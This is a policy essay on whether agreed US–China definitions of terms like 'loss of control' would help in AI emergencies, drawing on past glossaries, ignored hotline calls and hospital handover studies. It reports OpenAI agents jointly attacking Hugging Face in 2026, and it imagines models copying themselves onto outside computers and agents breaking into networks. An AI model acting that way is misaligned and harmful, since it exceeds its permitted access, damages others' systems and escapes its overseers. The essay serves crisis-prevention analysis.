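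Godwin, Kulpin and colleagues' *Critical Terminology Foundations (updated version)* added 20 more terms in 2014. Valery Yaschenko, who led the Russian side, said in the EastWest Institute's *Critical Terminology Foundations 2* that the aim was to avoid technical arguments and offer "clear and useful 'political' definitions". The institute planned to extend the work to Chinese, French, Hebrew and other languages.

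A few experts had agreed on these terms, but their governments had not necessarily done so. In June 2013, two years after the first list, Giles and Hagestad (2013) compared Chinese, Russian and English usage in *Divided by a common language* and still found no commonly agreed definitions, or even concepts, of cybersecurity. They thought this would make it extremely difficult for the US and UK to engage with Russia and China on the subject.

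That year, the American and Russian governments decided to use the existing link between their Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers for formal inquiries about cybersecurity incidents "of national concern", according to a White House fact sheet published by The American Presidency Project. Staff were already on duty there around the clock. The governments made this decision despite disagreeing about what cybersecurity was, and there is no known evidence that the experts' list played any part in it.

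Karl Rauscher, who led the American side, had called agreed terms "the prerequisite for rules of the road for cyber conflict", but no such rules followed. Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, the year of the second list. *US-Russian Contention in Cyberspace* (Zabierek, Lawrence and colleagues, 2021), written by an American and Russian team, still treated it as an open question whether such rules were necessary or even possible. Relations on cyber matters then improved for a few months. By November 2021 the two governments had an expert dialogue and had submitted a joint draft resolution to the United Nations, according to Digital Watch's *Cyber detente and the Biden-Putin Summit* (2021). Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine three months later. The agreed definitions did not change during this period, so they can hardly explain why relations improved or why the improvement ended.

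### How the AI glossary compares

The Brookings–CISS work has most in common with the 2008 nuclear glossary. Unofficial experts from the same two countries wrote both, many of them with close ties to their defence establishments, and both teams drew on official documents where they could. The 2008 preface states the principle behind the parallel lists, that people who cannot agree on a term should at least understand how the other side uses it. But the nuclear scientists applied this principle only to some terms, and they gave their most troublesome one, 威慑, a single definition. They had also held talks for two decades, and their technical vocabulary was fairly stable. The AI teams published their first lists less than five years after their first round of talks, and some of their sources already have newer versions.

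The five-power glossary helped inspire the AI glossary but resembles it least of the earlier ones. Governments negotiated every definition, so its entries have an official standing that the Brookings and CISS entries lack, but any of the five could keep a term out. Neither AI team could veto the other's definitions, which is probably why both could publish entries on autonomous weapons and loss of control. The two governments would be most tempted to drop those entries if they ever negotiated an official AI glossary.

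The cyber lists are the closest in size to the AI teams' work, with 40 terms against about 36, and they also cover a technology that was changing quickly. The dispute over whether "information security" includes political content is much the same as the one over whether a chatbot's forbidden opinions are a failure of AI 安全 (safety or security). The cyber experts agreed on wording that let them continue, but the AI teams have no joint wording and no entry on 安全.

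No known public record shows officials using any of the three glossaries in a crisis. This is weak evidence that nobody did, since governments keep such messages secret and interpreters have no reason to announce that they looked up a word. The glossaries were also meant mainly to help negotiators, who have months to argue over a sentence. But their authors would have had good reason to publicise a case in which a glossary prevented a dangerous misunderstanding, and the successes they do mention are better discussions and further glossaries.

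## Would agreed definitions help in an AI emergency?

Unlike a negotiator, an official who receives a warning about an AI system may have only an hour or two to understand it. Agreed definitions would help that official only if five things were true:

1. The two governments would exchange messages at all.
2. Misread terms would be a main cause of failure, more than distrust or missing facts.
3. The people who write and read the messages would know the definitions.
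4. The definitions would sort the likely cases quickly.
5. The definitions would still fit the technology.

The argument needs all five premises to be true, though each sounds plausible. If each had an 80% chance of being true, independently of the others, there would be about a one-in-three chance that all five were true. They aren't independent, since governments that trust each other enough to answer the phone would probably also train their staff. Agreed definitions could still do some good even if misread terms were only a minor cause of failure.

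Some specialists think agreed definitions are worth the effort. Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* puts them first among four functions of a standing dialogue, ahead of routine exchanges of information, procedures for notifying the other side, and reviews after an incident. A good reason, given in Elmgren and Koh's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, is that AI incidents are a new kind of threat, so neither government has shared definitions or procedures to fall back on.

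### Calls that nobody answered

The US and Chinese presidents have had a secure phone link since 1998, and their defence establishments since 2008. American officials have tried to reach Beijing in repeated crises, over these links and by other means. Most of the record below comes from *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026). The account of the 1998 call comes from RSIS (2023), a research school in Singapore, the account of the 2009 call from Fortune's *U.S. military called China on a crisis hotline* (2023), and the number of President George W. Bush's attempts from The Christian Science Monitor's *US-China conundrum*.

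| Event | What happened when the Americans tried to get in touch |
|---|---|
| 1998: Pakistan prepares to test nuclear weapons | President Bill Clinton uses the presidential link to ask Jiang Zemin to help dissuade Pakistan |
| 1999: the United States bombs the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by accident | Jiang refuses Clinton's call for several days |
| 2001: an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collide | Bush tries 12 times to reach Jiang and fails; the foreign ministry takes 12 hours to answer the American ambassador |
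| 2009: Chinese vessels surround an American surveillance ship | The phone rings and nobody picks it up; officials talk some 24 hours later |
| 2016: a Chinese vessel seizes an American underwater drone | The vessel acknowledges American radio messages and then ignores them |
| 2020: Beijing fears an American attack before the presidential election | General Mark Milley reaches his counterpart on the defence link and reassures him |
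| 2022: Speaker Nancy Pelosi visits Taiwan | Neither Milley nor the defence secretary can reach his counterpart |
| 2023: an American fighter shoots down a Chinese balloon | The Chinese defence minister declines the call |

The equipment on the US–China defence link worked. David Sedney, the former Pentagon official who negotiated the link, said in the Fortune article that Chinese staff answered test calls and thanked the Americans for holiday greetings. When Americans raised anything sensitive, he said, the staff promised to check with their leaders, but nothing happened.

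Beijing has reasons for this. After the balloon incident, its defence ministry said that Washington had "not created the proper atmosphere" for a conversation. Freeman and McFarland argue that Chinese leaders see hotlines as seatbelts for speeding drivers, a safety device that encourages Americans to take risks near China. A commentary on China-US Focus makes the Chinese case more directly, arguing that the United States should not provoke a crisis in the first place and talks about managing crises because it wants an excuse for its provocations. Junior Chinese officials who speak to a foreign government on their own initiative also risk accusations of foreign influence, so nobody wants to talk until the top leaders have settled on a response, which can take days.

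The rules of the defence link allow such delays. According to Fortune, the 2008 agreement gives the side that receives a request at least 48 hours to respond, though senior officials can still talk at once. Elmgren and Koh describe a stricter rule, which requires 48 hours' notice before a call. Under either rule, the link is slow for an AI incident. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July 2026. If the victim had been Chinese and American officials had requested a call when the attack began, their counterparts could have answered two days later, when it was nearly over, without breaking the agreement.

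This record comes almost entirely from American officials and scholars, and nobody has published a similar list of Chinese calls that Washington ignored. Washington has reportedly caused delays too. In September 2026 the two armed forces agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua's *Chinese, U.S. militaries agree to strengthen crisis communication, prevention* (2026). Two months later the talks were moving slowly because of disagreements within the American administration, according to a South China Morning Post report relayed by the Russian magazine Profile.

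The success in 2020 suggests that Beijing might answer when it wants information itself. Chinese leaders thought an attack might be coming and wanted to know whether it was. They would presumably also want to know if an American model was copying itself onto Chinese servers. Elmgren and Koh see signs that the two governments increasingly worry about the same risks. Xi has spoken of "technological loss of control" (技术失控), and China's 2025 emergency plan puts AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. Elmgren and Koh recommend a channel run by civilian agencies and limited to technical facts. Staff would use it regularly so that it still works when they need it.

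A warning also requires less than a conversation does. Freeman and McFarland support Christian Ruhl's proposal for a text-only line on which the recipient can acknowledge a message without replying. A junior official in Beijing could probably do that without waiting for the leadership. So the premise is fairly plausible for a danger that both countries face. It is much weaker in the case where a misunderstanding would be most dangerous, when an American AI system has broken into a Chinese ministry. That looks more like the balloon incident in reverse, and Beijing may prefer to show its anger by staying silent.

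### Distrust, missing facts and a letter from 2001

In Xiao and colleagues, Xiao Qian of CISS warns that "system failures may increasingly be seen as hostile intent". Shared definitions would not necessarily prevent this misunderstanding, which is about what the other government meant to do. A Chinese official can know exactly what an American means by "malfunction" and still think the American is lying.

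Participants in the Thailand talks played out a scenario in which a faulty weapon accidentally killed someone. The former senior official who described the exercise to DefenseScoop concluded that an armed force cannot prove a killing was accidental unless it has already done an enormous amount of work on safety standards and transparency. Neither country would let the other's government lead an inquiry into its forces, so the participants tried to write investigation standards that might persuade the other side that investigators would find the cause and that the weapon would stay out of service until it was fixed.

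Missing facts are just as serious a problem. As Al-Sayed pointed out, governments depend on companies for information about the most advanced models. The companies may not have it either. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and METR published its account of why in August. In the first hours after the attack, an American official who understood every term in the glossary might still not have known what to write.

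Misread terms rank third on the available evidence. They have caused trouble in negotiations, as when Shanahan's group discovered that it had been talking about two different kinds of autonomous weapon. But none of the accounts of the crises in the table attributes the failure to communicate to a misunderstood term. This may be partly because the two sides said so little to each other. Misreadings could become more common if the incident channel works better than its predecessors and the two sides exchange more messages.

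One of those crises also shows that a word with two meanings can be useful. On 1 April 2001, an American EP-3 spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan island. The Chinese pilot died, and the damaged EP-3 landed on Hainan, where China detained its crew of 24. Beijing demanded an apology, but Washington refused because it believed its crew had done nothing wrong. On 11 April the American ambassador, Joseph Prueher, delivered a letter that contained the words "very sorry" twice, once about the loss of the pilot and once because the plane had entered Chinese airspace and landed without verbal clearance.

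English speakers say "sorry" to offer condolences as well as to admit a mistake. Chinese state media translated the phrase as 深表歉意, roughly "expresses deep apologies", while American officials told reporters that the letter expressed regret and was not an apology. Each government could give its own public an acceptable account, and the crew left the next day. As an Atlantic Council analysis explains, Jiang could not appear to back down unless Washington gave him a way to save face. If the two governments had first had to agree on a definition of "sorry", one of them would have had to give way, and the crew might have stayed much longer.

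The letter's vagueness was safe because it concerned only blame. By the time Prueher delivered it, both governments knew where the plane and its crew were. Equal vagueness about whether a second spy plane was on its way would have been reckless. A message about AI can likewise be precise about what a system is doing and leave open whose fault it is. The term "loss of control" doesn't separate the two well, because it describes a system's condition but also suggests that somebody failed to control it. If the two governments agreed on a definition with legal consequences, such as the tests of state responsibility that Li Qiang discusses, officials might avoid the term, and perhaps avoid sending the warning.

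### The people on duty

A definition is useful in an emergency only if it reaches the people who handle the messages. Mishra (2024), in *China*, asked Tong Zhao, a nuclear policy expert at the Carnegie Endowment, who those people are in Beijing. Zhao said that a telecommunications directorate in the leadership's central office typically receives messages on the presidential link and forwards them. It reportedly also receives messages on the defence links and decides which military body to forward them to. There is little public information about this, but Zhao thinks it reasonable to assume that different offices and staff handle crisis messages and peacetime talks.

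An American warning might pass through a communications office, a translator, a ministry and an adviser to the leadership. If any of them had never seen the agreed definition, they would rely on ordinary usage. In ordinary Chinese, 失控 ("out of control") is used broadly, so a translator could easily choose it for a minor fault.

Another channel avoids most of these steps. Zhao describes a space hotline that lets an American military operations centre warn its Chinese counterparts of imminent satellite collisions without going through the foreign ministry or the embassy. Both ends have specialists, who can reasonably be expected to learn a technical vocabulary. Elmgren and Koh want something similar for AI. For the American end, they suggest the State Department, supported by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main point of contact with AI developers, and for the Chinese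 end, the Foreign Ministry together with the Cyberspace Administration of China.

This premise is probably the easiest of the five to make true, since it requires only that two small teams study a few pages and practise. Whether anyone intends to do so is unknown. Two days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, neither government had announced who would staff the channel, according to EconoTimes. A text-only line would also help, because a reader can look up an unfamiliar term, whereas an interpreter on a phone call has to choose a translation at once. The first hotline between Washington and Moscow carried telegraph messages partly to give leaders time to read before they answered.

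### One sentence, read in two capitals

Suppose Beijing sends Washington a one-sentence message, "We have a loss-of-control incident." An AI agent that schedules cargo at the port of Ningbo has been sending commands, without being told to, to shipping companies' computers, including a few in California. Engineers have already disconnected it. The Chinese drafter follows Li's definition, under which a system that departs from its intended objectives is out of control, even if people can stop it.

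The American reader, who knows the Brookings definition, concludes that nobody can direct or oversee the system. Washington tells power companies to prepare for an attack and starts cutting network connections to China. Chinese engineers see the connections fail. They know their system has been off for an hour, so they may suspect the Americans are using a small accident as an excuse for something else.

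Suppose Washington sends Beijing the same sentence. A model at an American laboratory has copied itself to outside computers, some of them in China, and nobody can delete all the copies. By the American definition, this is about as serious as an incident can be. But the Chinese duty officer reads 失控, which under Li's definition covers everything from a scheduling error to an incident like this one. So the officer asks for details, and the copies spread during the wait for a reply.

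A denial could be even more dangerous than a warning. Suppose an American company's agent breaks into a Chinese government network during a test, and the company's staff can watch it and switch it off. To reassure Beijing, Washington writes, "There has been no loss of control." This is true by the American definition, but by Li's it means that the agent is doing what people intended and that they are effectively overseeing it, so Washington would be telling Beijing that the break-in was deliberate.

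An agreed definition would prevent all three misunderstandings if both sides used it. This is the strongest evidence that definitions would help in an emergency, though the incidents are invented. But the sender would still have to decide whether the definition applied, and any definition that depends on what people are able to do will be hard to apply while they are still trying to do it. Even after METR had investigated, it was arguable whether anybody had been "unable" to oversee OpenAI's agents. An official who had to settle that question before sending a warning would send it too late, and one who guessed might have to withdraw it.

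Exercises could show how much agreed definitions matter in an emergency, but the closest ones have tested something else. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency at RAND, the American research organisation. The players formed a mock National Security Council committee and recommended a response for the US government. Such an exercise can show how American officials might argue among themselves, but not how a rival government would read what they wrote. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown*, the players received ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a leading AI laboratory, followed by signs of foreign interference. Their position was much closer to that of someone who receives a one-sentence warning, but the ambiguity was in the intelligence, not the terminology.

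No known published experiment has compared teams that shared definitions with teams that did not. Running one would be fairly cheap. The International Crisis Group has suggested that US–China defence dialogues might include joint crisis simulations. The organisers of such a simulation could give some pairs of Chinese and American teams a glossary, others a list of plain questions and others nothing, and count how often the team receiving a message was wrong about whether a system was still running.

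### Definitions that go out of date

Both entries on loss of control came out in January 2026 and refer to "an AI system". Six months later, about 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in an attack they had organised among themselves. It is unclear whether they were one system or 700. If staff could stop 690 of them, an official who counted 700 systems would report that ten were out of control. An official who counted one system might report either that people could still direct it or that they could not. The glossary does not cover this case, presumably because it was written for one model that does one thing at a time.

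General wording lasts longer than technical wording. "Unable to direct or oversee" doesn't refer to a specific technology, and officials could probably apply it to a swarm of agents if they first agreed on how to count. A definition based on consequences might last longer still. Elmgren and Koh define an AI incident as a discrete event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and requires an urgent, large-scale response. This definition applies regardless of the number of agents. But it leaves out a harmless intrusion that looks like an attack, which may be the event that most needs explaining.

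Agreed glossaries are slow to revise. The five nuclear powers needed more than ten years to produce two editions of theirs, on a subject that changes far more slowly than AI. *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?* (Dong, 2025) suggests that the difficulty is not only procedural, because nuclear weapons have measurable dangers, such as blast and radiation, whereas AI is "a blank canvas" whose risks governments and companies compete to define in ways that suit them. Dong therefore considers a single framework for AI risk neither achievable nor necessary. If that is right, each new edition of an agreed glossary would reopen the dispute over how to define the risks, which is a good argument for parallel definitions.

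Competition over definitions mainly affects broad terms. Whoever defines "unacceptable risk" may win markets, but an unusual definition of "switched off" would bring little advantage. Two governments could quickly agree on what "switched off" means while still competing to define "unacceptable risk".

### The same warnings as plain facts

Both warnings from the earlier example become much clearer if the sender answers five questions instead of using the label. All times are in UTC, and the details are invented.

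| Question | Beijing's message about the port agent | Washington's message about the copied model |
|---|---|---|
| Which system is it? | An AI agent that schedules cargo in Ningbo. A port company runs it. No government body ordered its actions. | A model that an American company is developing. No government body ordered its actions. |
| What is it doing? | From 06:10 to 07:05 it sent false commands to shipping companies' computers. | It is copying itself to outside computers and trying to rent more. |
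| Can anyone stop it? | Yes. Engineers disconnected it at 07:05, and it has sent nothing since. | Only in part. The company shut down its own machines at 13:20. Copies elsewhere are still running. |
| Where has it spread? | It reached 40 computers in China and six in California. Engineers have found no copies of it. | To at least 30 computers in the United States and 12 in China. A list of addresses follows. |
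| What is the sender doing? | Checking all 46 computers. The next message will come at 09:00. | Deleting copies in the United States. Please isolate the 12 computers. The next message will come at 15:00. |

The American reader can now see that there is no reason to cut connections to China, and the Chinese reader knows which 12 computers to isolate. Neither needs to know what the other side means by "loss of control".

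Plain facts do not remove distrust, since a government can lie about disconnecting an agent as easily as about an accident. But American technicians could check the six computers in California to see whether the false commands stopped at 07:05, while they would have no way to check a claim that the agent had been "out of control".

Ordinary words also need care. "Stop" could mean that engineers paused a program, disconnected it or deleted it, and the message about the port agent is clear only because it specifies which. A hurried translator might also turn "engineers have found no copies" into the stronger claim "there are no copies".

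Hospitals have measured the effect of using a fixed format to pass on information. When a shift ends, doctors brief their replacements on each patient, and misunderstandings between staff are a leading cause of serious medical errors. Starmer and colleagues (2014), in *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program*, introduced a standard handover called I-PASS for trainee doctors at nine hospitals and compared error rates before and after. *I-PASS-Based Handoff Pilot in a High-Volume Urban Hospital* lists the five parts of the handover: how ill the patient is, a summary of the case, a list of things to do, what to watch for, and a synthesis by the receiving doctor.

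The study covered 10,740 admissions. Medical errors fell 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions, and preventable harm to patients fell 30%, from 4.7 to 3.3. soon.works' *Does a Structured Handover Actually Reduce Errors?* points out that the study had no randomisation and no control group over the same period, so something else may have caused part of the improvement. Errors did not fall significantly at three of the nine hospitals. The programme also included training, observation by senior doctors and a campaign to keep people using it, so the study can't separate the effect of the format from the effects of these other measures.

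I-PASS specifies what doctors should report and in what order, but it doesn't include definitions of diseases, which they learned in medical school. The study therefore supports something like the five questions above, but provides very little evidence about whether American and Chinese officials should agree on the meaning of "loss of control". Its participants were also colleagues who speak the same language and want the same patient to recover, advantages that rival governments lack and that a reporting format can't provide.

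The last part of I-PASS may be the most useful for an incident channel. In it, the receiving doctor repeats the main points so the first doctor can correct any mistake at once. If Washington had replied to the one-sentence warning with "We understand that nobody can stop the system", Beijing could have corrected that reading within minutes, without a glossary. But this works only if the recipient replies. An automatic acknowledgement like the one Ruhl proposes would confirm that the message had arrived, but not that anyone had understood it.

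### What the glossary adds

In some emergencies, reporting the facts has not been enough. In January 1990 an Avianca airliner ran out of fuel and crashed near New York, killing 73 people. The crew had told controllers that they were running out of fuel and had asked for "priority", but had not used the word "emergency", which would have moved the plane to the front of the queue. American investigators listed the lack of standard terms for a plane low on fuel among the factors that contributed to the crash.

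A few agreed words can save lives if the recipient knows what to do on receiving each one. An incident channel could use one word to mean "act now" and another to mean "for your information". Similarly, doctors using I-PASS start by classing each patient as stable, unstable or a "watcher", someone who may get worse. Labels like these are much easier to agree on than a definition of loss of control because they describe the response the sender wants rather than the nature of the machine.

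The glossary would help the people who design such a form before an emergency. They could learn from the entries on 失控 and 可控 that "out of control" and "controllable" are unsafe words to use in it, and replace them with questions about whether anyone can stop the system. During the emergency, the official on duty would need only the form.

The definitions also help people who read the other country's documents outside an emergency. Wang Zhiyuan's commentary on Huxiu used 失控 for 306 AI incidents in July 2026 alone. An American analyst who knew only the Brookings definition might conclude that hundreds of systems had escaped human direction in a month. After reading Li's entry, the analyst would realise that many of these incidents might be small and already over. This mistake would do less damage in an analyst's report than in a crisis, but analysts have many more chances to make it.

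Negotiators can use the glossary to find questions they still need to ask. After the Shenzhen summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). "Involved" could mean that an officer makes one informed decision at launch, as in the American entry on meaningful human control, or confirms each target, as in the Chinese entry. Anyone who has read both entries would know to ask which was meant before officials turn the leaders' remark into a written commitment.

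R. David Edelman, a member of the American delegation, said in the Brookings podcast that the dialogue takes place in a context "not of mutual trust, but of mutual interest". Even without trust, each side benefits from knowing how the other thinks. For example, an American who knows that Chinese experts count a misbehaving system as out of control can predict how Beijing will classify an incident, even if Beijing's account of it is false.

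The talks also create personal contacts, who may matter more in a crisis than the text the participants wrote. Freeman and McFarland partly credit unofficial channels for the successful call in 2020, because those channels had passed Chinese fears of an American attack on to the US defence establishment. Both used to work at the US Institute of Peace, which had an interest in such exchanges, so they may overstate the channels' role. But a Pentagon official who hears from a retired colleague that Beijing is frightened has a reason to call, even without agreed definitions.
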